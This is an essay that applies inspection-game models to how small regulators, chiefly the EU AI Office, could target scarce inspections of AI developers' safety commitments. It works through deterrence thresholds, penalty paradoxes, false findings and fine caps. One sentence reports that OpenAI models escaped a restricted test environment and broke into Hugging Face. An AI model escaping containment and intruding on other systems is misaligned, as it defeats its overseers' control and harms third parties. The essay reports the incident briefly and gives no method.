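# Allocating limited inspection effort to verify AI developers' compliance with safety commitments

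## The rules, the inspectors and their capacity

Laws in the European Union and California, and from 1 January 2027 in New York, require developers of the most capable AI models to manage severe risks in specified ways, and make public bodies responsible for checking that they do. These bodies are small and have much to check. Tax authorities, environmental agencies and arms-control inspectorates have faced the same shortage of inspection capacity for decades. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and economists have studied the problem using inspection games, which are models in which an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party with a reason to cheat each choose what to do based on what the other is likely to do.

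The requirements that AI regulators check often began as voluntary promises. In 2023, Anthropic published a document setting out which dangerous abilities it would test its models for and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents. From here on, a "safety commitment" is a statement by which a developer binds itself to a safety practice, whether in its own published document, a code it signed or an agreement. A developer's "safety framework" is the document in which it says how it will judge and handle severe risks from its models.

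A framework is too large to check all at once, so inspectors check individual provisions. A provision is a single requirement in a law, code or safety framework that can be checked separately. One sentence can contain several provisions. For example, if a developer promises to "test every new model for hacking ability before release and again every six months", an inspector could check whether it ran the test at all, whether it did so before release, whether it repeated the test on time, and whether the test was any good. An inspection is any check, requiring significant effort, of whether a developer complied with a provision, from demanding documents to running tests on the model itself.

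### How a promise becomes checkable

Before these laws, an outsider who doubted a developer's word could read little beyond what the company chose to publish. The EU's AI Act changed this with two sets of duties. Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against attackers. The European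 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among these risks incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and loss of human control over models.

A duty to "mitigate systemic risks" is hard to inspect because it doesn't specify what would count as a breach. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework, apply it, and report to the regulator on each covered model. The developer's own promises then become the standard for judging whether it has met a legal duty. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*,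 names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show by some other route that it does.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. The state's Attorney General enforces the law in court, and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's Attorney General brings cases under the act, and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services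 handles the filings.

Both American laws rely heavily on what the developer chose to write in its framework, which gives companies an incentive to promise little so that they have little to break. The EU can also assess whether the framework meets Article 55, and it can test the model, a power that neither state's law includes. A Californian prosecutor has to rely on published documents, incident reports, insiders' accounts and the ordinary tools of civil investigation. Most of what follows therefore uses the EU's regulator as its example.

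### What the AI Office may do, and in what order

That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. During that year, it could make requests and give advice but could not compel providers to act.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and that the formal powers, which form a sequence, are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

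1. **Documents (Article 91).** A request for information is a formal demand that a developer document how it complies. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The Office may test the model itself, or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds: the documents were insufficient to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. On the first ground the Office has to try paper before it tries the model. On the second it need not.

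3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, draws attention to a softer exit. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This is a second way in which a voluntary promise hardens into a provision.

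4. **Fines (Article 101).** The ceiling is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules, gives the Commission deep access when it evaluates a model. The Commission may ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing, so that the developer cannot learn what they were looking for.

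Under the same regulation, a provider accused in preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond in writing. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures based on a prima facie finding of infringement, even before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and for a continuing violation this limitation period starts only when the violation stops. Each request for information or for access restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, with extra time while a case is before the Court of Justice. This matters for planning inspections because a violation that nobody checks for this year can still be fined later. If the Office has a one in ten chance of checking a given provision each year, independently of other years, it has about a 41 percent chance of checking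 it at least once in five years. But a later check only helps if it can still reveal the earlier violation. A missing document may still be missing in 2030, while a test that the developer should have run on an unreleased model in 2026 may be impossible to reconstruct.

Two gaps in coverage currently limit what the Office can inspect. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and advises developers to check which of their models the rules already cover. The second gap is conduct inside a company before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays New York Times reporters' judgement that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because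 it generally exempts testing done before release. Some of the conduct that developers promise to control in their safety frameworks happens at that stage.

### The staff

The AI Safety unit, or A3, would carry out any evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that it had 36 people at the end of July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article drawing on Politico, reported 37. A Commission official told Soares that the unit had 38 people, the regulation and compliance unit had another 34, and the whole Office had 145.

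Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The New York Times figure in late September, again cited by Uuk, was about 40. The Commission's own two numbers differ slightly, but the difference doesn't affect anything below. The figure of 145 is misleading because it covers all six of the Office's teams, and half of those people work in neither of the two enforcement units.

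The Commission has proposed adding 38 enforcement staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 new positions are expected across the two units during 2027. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have roughly 110 people in total.

Outside groups want more staff than that. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech business bulletin, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks, and the Swedish outlet Dagens PS says over 150 will probably be needed. These look like one estimate repeated by several outlets, so their agreement adds little support. Dagens PS also blames slow recruitment largely on EU pay scales, which are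 uncompetitive with industry salaries.

The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and appoint outsiders to run evaluations. Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to assess the most advanced models even thinner than the Office's own staff. The procedural rules probably shrink that pool further, because the Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with any provider over at least the previous twelve months, and many people who know how to test these models learned by working for the companies that make them.

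### The task

About a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, each with dozens of commitments. The arithmetic below gives a rough sense of scale, but its inputs are assumptions because nobody has published the cost of inspecting a provision.

Suppose 12 developers each have 40 provisions, 480 in all. An inspector can check three quarters of them (360) from documents, at two person-weeks each. The remaining 120 need a test on the model, at twenty person-weeks each. Checking everything once a year would take 720 plus 2,400, or 3,120 person-weeks. If half of the safety unit's 38 people each spend 44 weeks a year on inspections, the unit has 836 person-weeks available, enough for about 27 percent of the work.

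With the recommended 160 staff on the same terms, the Office would have 3,520 person-weeks and could check everything once. The close match between the recommended staffing and the workload is a coincidence of the inputs. If each developer released a second major model in the year, the tests would have to be repeated and the workload would rise to 5,520 person-weeks. Frontier developers release major models more than twice a year. The real list of regulated firms is also longer than twelve. The trade outlet Forkast reports, without confirmation from the Commission, that the Office sent its first requests for information to over 30 providers. The same staff also police transparency duties and banned practices for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

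Tests take up 2,400 of the 3,120 person-weeks, so a short-staffed office will be tempted to inspect only documents, which come from the developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims such as compute use and evaluation results. An office that reads every framework but tests no models would have a high inspection rate and might still miss most of what matters.

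### Why the choice of target changes behaviour

The Office must therefore choose what to inspect, and the developers know this. A developer that learns where the inspectors look can put its compliance effort there and save money elsewhere.

AI Founders has already told its Czech readers that with 36 officials, enforcement would be selective and driven by complaints, so their short-term risk was a complaint rather than a random audit. It was writing for companies that use AI as well as those that build it, but the same reasoning applies to developers. Christoph, by contrast, argues that large online platforms took the EU's Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission send information requests and open proceedings, even though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He gives no measurements, and it is hard to know what the platforms would have done otherwise,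 but his account suggests that inspections can change the conduct of firms that are never inspected.

People already disagree about where the effort should go. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks without neglecting biological risks and loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against putting all the resources into cybersecurity and loss of control in response to headlines. If developers could read either plan in advance, they would learn something about which provisions they could safely neglect.

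How far developers would neglect their commitments depends on four quantities. The inspection probability (q) is the chance that the regulator inspects a given provision at a given developer in a year. The detection probability (d) is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists, and it is lower for a quick look at a policy document than for a week spent examining the model. The gain from violation (b) is what the developer saves or earns by not complying, for instance by skipping a month of tests and releasing ahead of a rival. The loss on detection (F) is all the harm to the developer when the regulator finds the violation, including fines, lost sales and a damaged reputation. The regulator controls q by choosing where to send inspectors, and partly controls d by choosing how long they stay. It has much less control over b, which competition between developers can raise from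 one month to the next.

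## Working out how much inspection makes compliance pay

Take one developer and one provision, such as a promise to test every new model for hacking ability before release. Skipping the test gains the developer b, say by letting it release a month early, and costs it F if an inspection takes place (probability q) and finds the violation (probability d). On average the violation is worth b − qdF, while complying brings neither the gain nor the risk. A developer that cares only about expected profit therefore complies when

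q × d × F ≥ b.

Dividing both sides by dF gives the lowest inspection probability at which complying pays, the deterrence threshold:

q* = b / (dF).

Suppose skipping the test is worth €200 million to the developer, an inspection has an even chance of detecting this (d = 0.5), and discovery costs the developer €1 billion (F). The threshold is 200 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.4, so the regulator needs a 40 percent chance of inspecting this provision each year. If F is €500 million, the threshold doubles to 0.8. If F is €300 million, the threshold is 1.33, and no inspection rate is high enough, because even a certain inspection would cost the developer €150 million on average, less than the €200 million it gains.

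Better inspection can make compliance pay in that last case, though more frequent inspection can't. If d rises to 0.8, the expected loss when inspection is certain is €240 million and the threshold falls to 0.83. Taking away the gain would also work. If the regulator could delay the rushed release long enough to cancel the €200 million head start, F would rise from €300 million to €500 million and, with d unchanged, the threshold would be 0.8.

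If the AI Office's safety unit spread its estimated 27 percent coverage evenly over all provisions and d were 0.5, it would catch 13.5 percent of violations, and F would have to be at least 7.4 times b. Violations are more likely to be caught if the evidence lasts. Even a one in ten chance each year adds up to about 41 percent over the five-year limitation period. That just exceeds the threshold of 0.4, provided the evidence survives and the developer minds a loss in 2030 as much as a loss today.

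### When the regulator also chooses

The calculation so far treats q as a fixed number, like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island. Tsebelis's example was a driver deciding whether to speed, when the police patrol less if drivers obey the limit.

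To include the regulator's choice, the model needs two more quantities. An inspection costs the regulator k, and a detection is worth H to it, for instance because it can stop the violation before more harm follows. Let k be €1 million and H €20 million, with b, d and F as in the first example. The average results, in millions of euros, are:

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
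| Regulator inspects | developer 0, regulator −1 | developer −300, regulator +9 |
| Regulator does not inspect | developer 0, regulator 0 | developer +200, regulator 0 |

Neither side can settle on one action. If the developer always complied, the regulator would save €1 million by not inspecting. If the regulator never inspected, the developer would violate and gain €200 million. Inspecting would then be worthwhile, which would make complying worthwhile again.

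The only outcome in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone (a Nash equilibrium) has both of them acting at random. Call the probability of a violation v. An inspection brings the regulator vdH on average and costs k. If vdH were larger than k, the regulator would always inspect, and if it were smaller, the regulator would never inspect. It is willing to do either only when the two are equal, so

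v = k / (dH) = 1 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.1.

By the same reasoning, the developer is willing to either comply or violate only when q = b/(dF) = 0.4. No one has to choose at random for this to hold. If one in ten similar developers violates and the regulator can't tell which, the regulator faces the same choice as it would with a single developer that violates 10% of the time.

F does not appear in the formula for v, so if the legislature doubles F to €2 billion, developers still violate 10 percent of the time. The inspection probability falls from 40 to 20 percent. This is the paradox of penalties. In Tsebelis's account, a higher penalty reduces violations at first, but the police then notice that they are catching fewer drivers and enforce less, and drivers go back to violating as often as before. He showed that rewards for obeying the law also leave the violation rate unchanged. He restated the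 claim about penalties in a follow-up paper, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

The algebra also implies that reducing violations requires changing the regulator's incentives. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes a "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. If developers had to keep test records in a standard format and this halved the cost of an inspection, v would fall from 10 to 5 percent.

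The paradox holds only within limits. If dF is smaller than b, the developer always violates, so raising F from €300 million to €500 million in the example would cut the violation rate from 100 to 10 percent. Further increases would not lower it. The result also assumes that H stays the same when F rises. If the regulator gains income or prestige from large fines, H rises with F and v falls. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) starts from a standard analysis in which fines deter violations, and its experiment found that they did.

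Other critics question whether Tsebelis's payoffs fit real offenders. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from British criminal justice and concludes that severity may affect offending, but less reliably than incentives to obey the law. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result that severity has no effect on offending misleading for tax evasion, because the players' payoffs are not independent.

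*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* finds that a higher penalty can weaken deterrence when an authority delegates monitoring to an agent and can see only how many offenders the agent catches. In that case, a higher expected punishment can reduce the maximum amount of monitoring the authority can get the agent to do. A legislature that judged an inspectorate by its number of findings could run into this problem.

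It is also uncertain whether real players would settle at 40 and 10 percent. Tsebelis argues that they would reach those rates even if they just switched to whatever had worked better in the last period. But Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study the same game in AI training, between a model that answers questions and a second model that decides whether to audit the answers, and find that players who adjust gradually do not in general converge to the equilibrium. If regulators and developers also adjust gradually, inspections might rise after each scandal and fall after a few quiet years, and violations might then move in the opposite direction.

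### Announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it

The paradox arises because the regulator decides whether to inspect when it can no longer influence the developer's decision. Suppose the regulator could instead announce in advance a 41 percent inspection probability that it could not later abandon. A violation would then earn the developer €200 million but cost it an average of €205 million, so the developer would comply.

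The binding policy can be much better for the regulator. Suppose each violation does €50 million of harm to the public, which the earlier table left out because inspecting after a violation can't undo it. In the equilibrium, a 10 percent violation rate causes an average of €5 million of harm a year, and the inspections only just pay for themselves. Under the binding policy there are no violations, and inspections cost an average of €410,000 a year. Higher penalties also become useful again. If F doubles, an inspection rate slightly above 20 percent is enough to deter violations, and the regulator can send the spare inspectors to other provisions or other developers.

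Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field, argue that it applies naturally to inspection because an inspector can announce a strategy and bind itself to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) considers an inspector with a few inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. It shows that if the inspector announces the same random schedule it would have used anyway, and is bound to follow it, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain.

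An inspection policy is hard to sustain once it succeeds. If every developer complies, inspections cost money and find nothing, so the regulator saves money by skipping them. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) illustrates this with the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration saved money by increasingly trusting manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency.

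Random inspection makes the problem worse, because a developer that receives no visit can't tell whether the draw passed it over or the regulator quietly stopped inspecting. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, an inspector that can't bind itself therefore gains nothing from randomising. It does best with predictable inspections, because the inspected party notices if one fails to happen and stops expecting others. An inspector that can bind itself does better with random inspections, which achieve the same compliance at lower cost. (Their result depends on repeated dealings and on lapses that persist long enough for a later inspection to find them.)

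Wagner and Knoepfle describe two ways institutions make random inspection credible. One body can plan the inspections while another carries them out, and the inspectors can keep records that outsiders can check. The AI Office could have its scientific panel draw the list of provisions to inspect, then publish how many of those inspections it completed. A budget cut could still defeat the policy, so the Office would have to announce a rate it could afford in a bad year.

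### What people do in experiments

The paradox depends on people thinking carefully about an opponent's incentives, and laboratory experiments test whether they do. After an earlier study, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran two experiments with 196 people in Leipzig, reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Participants first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors, with new groups each round. Either thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one thief and could pay 5 points to inspect, receiving 10 if there had been a theft.

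The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the second experiment reversed the order. An inspection always revealed any theft, so d was 1. The formulas above predict an inspection rate of 5/6, or 83 percent, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20 percent, under the high one. They predict a theft rate of 5/10, or 50 percent, under both.

Over 5,880 decisions, the higher penalty reduced inspection, though by less than predicted. It also reduced theft, which in theory should have stayed the same, and this effect appeared to be the stronger of the two. Inspectors checked too much under the high penalty and too little under the low one. Rauhut and Junker compared these results with simulations of players who learn imperfectly or make random errors. They concluded that punishment deters because people are less rational than the equilibrium requires.

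A recent experiment suggests that enforcers may not ease off at all. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three and gave each group a donation of 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. One member could take the donation. Another, the enforcer, chose the chance of detecting this, from 25 to 85 percent, at a cost that rose from 75 to 750 points. The sanction ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Depending on the version, the third member chose the sanction, the enforcer chose it, or a computer drew it at random.

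When a person chose the sanction, enforcers picked higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. When the computer drew the sanction, their choices showed no clear relation to its size. There is little evidence about the highest sanction, because only 4 of the 151 groups in which a person chose the sanction had it. Where the enforcer set both the sanction and the detection probability, strict people may have chosen higher levels of each. The enforcers also weren't paid for catching anyone, so the experiment tests how people use enforcement powers more than it tests the equilibrium formula.

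Potential takers saw the sanction but not the detection probability, and the researchers paid them for guessing that probability correctly. Their average guess hardly changed with the sanction. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions, another third expected less, and the rest expected no change or made guesses with no clear pattern. So a regulator can't assume that developers will infer a high inspection rate from a large maximum fine. If it wants q to affect their decisions, it has to tell them roughly what q is.

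The experiments give conflicting results on how much sanctions matter once people have formed their beliefs. In the charity experiment, fewer people took the money when the sanction was higher. In an earlier taking game, *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) found that the expected probability of punishment strongly influenced potential violators, while the size of the sanction did not. All of these participants played for tens of euros at most. A developer with a legal department may calculate more carefully, which would bring its behaviour closer to the equilibrium and make the paradox more relevant.

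### When inspectors accuse a compliant developer

Inspections can also find violations that didn't happen. An inspector may conclude that a developer skipped a test that it ran but recorded badly, or may judge an evaluation inadequate when most experts would accept it. The published version of *Inspection games* (Avenhaus et al., 2002) therefore bases its general framework on statistical hypothesis testing, where a test can miss a real effect or report one that isn't there.

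Let a be the chance that an inspection wrongly finds a violation at a compliant developer. If a false finding costs the developer as much as a true one, complying now carries an expected loss of qaF, and the threshold becomes

q* = b / ((d − a)F).

With b at €200 million, F at €1 billion, d at 0.5 and a at 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. At a = 0.3, the regulator would have to inspect every year. If a equalled d, inspection would not deter violations, because a developer would be equally likely to lose F whether or not it complied.

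Compliant developers lose money to false findings even when deterrence works. At q = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the loss averages €50 million a year per developer on this provision alone. The risk of a false finding grows with the number of provisions. A developer with 40 provisions, each with a 40 percent chance of inspection and a 10 percent chance of a false finding when inspected, has about an 80 percent chance of at least one false finding a year. Most provisions would carry a much smaller F than €1 billion, but a developer in this position would still have good reason to fight every request for documents.

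A second review can remove much of this cost. If independent reviewers uphold 90 percent of true findings and only 20 percent of false ones, d falls to 0.45 and a to 0.02. The threshold then drops from 0.5 to about 0.47, and the compliant developer's expected loss falls from €50 million to about €9 million. The provider's right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings could serve the same purpose if the officials who read the answers are willing to change their minds.

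False alarms also weaken the regulator's incentive to inspect. If a false finding costs it W, perhaps through a lost court case, the violation rate in the game without a binding policy becomes (k + aW)/(dH + aW). With W at €10 million and the earlier figures, the rate rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Agarwal and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for their AI auditor, which is penalized when it flags a good answer. They adjust both models' rewards during training and report up to 52 percent fewer hallucinations (confident but false outputs) on programming benchmarks. A regulator has far less freedom to make such adjustments, since changing F usually takes new legislation.

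### What the legal penalties can deter

The statutes set the part of F that is easiest to measure. The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

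If the fine were the developer's only loss, a regulator could deter gains of up to q × d × F. The table shows this limit for d = 0.5, first with a 40 percent chance of inspection and then with a certain one. The turnovers are examples.

| Law and case | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at q = 0.4 | Largest gain deterred at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | €3 million | €7.5 million |
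| EU, turnover €10 billion | €300 million | €60 million | €150 million |
| EU, turnover €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €300 million | €750 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |

These are upper limits, because a regulator can impose less than the maximum. If the Commission typically imposed half the maximum, every EU figure for gains would halve.

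Critics who say that the fines are too small are right about provisions that are expensive to comply with. A month's lead over a rival might be worth €200 million to a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, and a fine alone would not deter that developer even if inspection were certain. Even if California inspected every time, it would have to prove 400 separate violations at the maximum penalty to make a $200 million gain unprofitable. A court might count each model or each missed test as a separate violation, but it would be unlikely to find that many.

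Many provisions are much cheaper to comply with, though. If a developer saves €100,000 by not updating a document, a €15 million fine gives a threshold of 0.1 / (0.5 × 15), or about 1.3 percent. If the saving were $100,000, the threshold under California's cap would be 20 percent. Fines can therefore get developers to keep up routine filings with little inspection, yet fail to deter them from neglecting the costly testing that safety depends on most.

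Defenders of the laws reply that a developer stands to lose more than the fine. For example, the Commission can restrict market access. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a developer merely for refusing a request for information. Wagner and Knoepfle likewise include extra bureaucracy, damaged reputation and limits on trade among the sanctions in their model.

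F should include these losses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that detection brings the developer with a turnover of €10 billion the maximum fine of €300 million, €100 million in lost business from customers who read about it, and a 5 percent chance of a market suspension that would cost €1 billion. F is then 300 + 100 + 50, or €450 million. For a gain of €200 million the threshold is 0.89, which is high but no longer impossible. If the chance of suspension were 50 percent, F would be €900 million and the threshold 0.44. Whether the EU can deter highly profitable violations at a realistic inspection rate may thus depend on how willing developers think the Commission is to take a popular model off the market. A government will hesitate to do so if its own offices and businesses rely on that model.

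The loss of reputation depends on publicity. If the Commission settles a violation in a compliance dialogue without announcing it, customers have nothing to react to. In California and New York, where the fines are small, publicity would have to supply nearly all the deterrence, and a public lawsuit by the Attorney General might deter developers more than the penalty it seeks.

Boeing's operating loss after two 737 MAX crashes and a worldwide grounding exceeded $20 billion, according to Wagner and Knoepfle, which shows how far F can exceed any fine. But the company would have lost much less if an inspector had discovered a skipped test before any accident. The prospect of large losses after a crash also did not stop Boeing from compromising safety to rush the aircraft's development while its regulator was checking very little of its work.

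## Choosing which developers to inspect

When several developers share one inspection budget, inspecting one leaves less time for the others. In an invented example, a regulator can carry out a total of two inspections a year at five developers, A to E. Each developer has one provision that it would violate if nobody checked. The table gives each developer's deterrence threshold, the harm its violation would do (in arbitrary units), and the harm divided by the threshold. This ratio is the harm prevented per unit of inspection if the regulator inspects just enough to make that developer comply.

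| Developer | Deterrence threshold (q*) | Harm from violation | Harm prevented per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 8 | 13.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 6.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 2 | 5.0 |
| E | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |

If the regulator is equally likely to inspect each developer, each has a 0.4 chance of inspection. That is enough to deter D and E, which prevents 3 of the 24 units of harm. A, B and C still violate, although they receive 1.2 of the two inspections on average.

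Now suppose the regulator announces inspection probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, and can't later abandon them. This uses 1.9 inspections and prevents 21 units. No other plan within the budget prevents more. Deterring all five would take 2.6 inspections, so the regulator must cut at least 0.6, and leaving D and E undeterred is the least harmful way to do it.

The equal plan looks slightly better if inspectors can stop a violation when they find it. With an even chance of detection, they would catch a fifth of the violations at A, B and C and prevent another 4.2 units on average. The total of 7.2 is still about a third of what the concentrated plan achieves.

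The drawback of concentrating inspections is that D and E also learn from the announcement that they are unlikely to be inspected. Even if one of them received all of the spare 0.1, it would expect a visit once in ten years, far too rarely to make it comply. Both therefore violate. The 3 units of harm could grow if risky work moves to these uninspected developers or if one of them trains a much more capable model. If the harm from D exceeded 3, the regulator would do better to deter D instead of C.

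Concentrating inspections on A, B and C also makes a binding policy harder to sustain, because visits there find nothing, while half of any visits to D or E would uncover a violation. A manager who counts findings would want to move the inspectors to D and E, and A, B and C would eventually notice the move.

### Concentrating on a few of many similar developers

In the example, the regulator has reason to favour A and B because they could do the most harm. Lando and Shavell (2004), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, argued that concentrating enforcement can be better even when all the potential violators are the same. Suppose ten identical developers each comply only if their chance of inspection is at least 0.5, and the regulator can make three inspections a year. Spreading the inspections evenly gives each developer a 0.3 chance of inspection and deters nobody. If the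 regulator instead picks any six and inspects each with probability 0.5, those six comply.

This works only if the six developers know they have been chosen. If the regulator drew six names and kept the list secret, each of the ten would estimate its chance of inspection at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and none would comply.

The regulator would struggle to justify this choice to the six selected developers, who pay for compliance while four identical competitors do not, though they did nothing to warrant the difference. Selecting developers by size or by the capability of their models is easier to justify, provided they can't easily change that characteristic to escape inspection. The economic case for concentrating inspections also depends on a small amount of inspection having little effect on a developer. If the first few visits to a developer produce most of the deterrence, the regulator should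 spread its inspections across more developers.

### When the regulator doesn't know the thresholds

A regulator can only estimate a developer's threshold. The next table compares plans for the same five developers under different beliefs about their thresholds. The figures are the expected units of harm prevented, out of 24.

| What the regulator believes about each threshold | 0.4 for everyone | 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for A, B and C | Best plan for that belief |
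|---|---|---|---|
| It equals the estimate | 3 | 21 | 21 (the same plan) |
| It lies anywhere within 0.2 of the estimate | 2.5 | 10.5 | 18.25 (A 1.0, B 0.8, E 0.2) |
| It could be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 9.6 | 14.3 | 18 (A and B 1.0) |
| It could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but low values are likelier | 15.4 | 18.6 | 19.2 (A 0.81, B 0.76, C 0.37, D 0.06) |

In the second row, a plan aimed exactly at the estimates has only an even chance of deterring each of the three developers it covers, so it loses half its value. The regulator does better to drop C and use that effort to add a safety margin at A and B, so moderate uncertainty makes the best plan more concentrated.

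The assumption used in the last row favours spreading inspections across developers. The chance of a threshold lying at or below q is 1 − (1 − q)², so an inspection probability of 0.4 has a 64 percent chance of deterring a developer. The first inspections at each firm now add the most deterrence, and the equal plan prevents 15.4 units instead of 3. Even here, E gets no inspections, because inspecting A or B prevents much more.

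The regulator can make a larger mistake if A's gain is so great that its threshold is really 1.33, because A will then violate however often it is inspected. The 0.8 inspections meant to deter A would be mostly wasted. With 1.8 inspections, the regulator could instead deter B, C, D and E and prevent 14 units of harm, compared with 11 under the original plan. So before concentrating on the most dangerous developer, a regulator has to check that inspections and penalties can change that developer's behaviour. If they can't, the regulator needs a larger penalty or a way to block the release.

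### Models with many inspectors or many cheats

The five-developer example treats inspectors as interchangeable. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki et al., 2015) drops this assumption. In its model, an auditor has several inspectors, each able to check only certain targets, and one potential violator chooses which target to attack. A typical case is a hospital protecting patient records from its own staff. The auditor announces the probability of inspecting each target and the severity of punishment, and severe punishment also hurts the auditor. The main result is an algorithm that approximates the auditor's best policy to any desired precision, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of targets and the precision required.

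Specialisation matters in the invented case as well. Suppose the regulator's two inspections come from two people, one qualified to assess only A and B, the other only C, D and E. The first can't deter both A and B, which together need 1.4 inspections, so the best choice is A. The second can deter C and D with 0.9. This plan prevents 15 units instead of 21, and B violates its commitments even though the second inspector has time to spare. An AI regulator with enough staff in total could face the same problem if, for example, too few of them could judge a test for biological risks.

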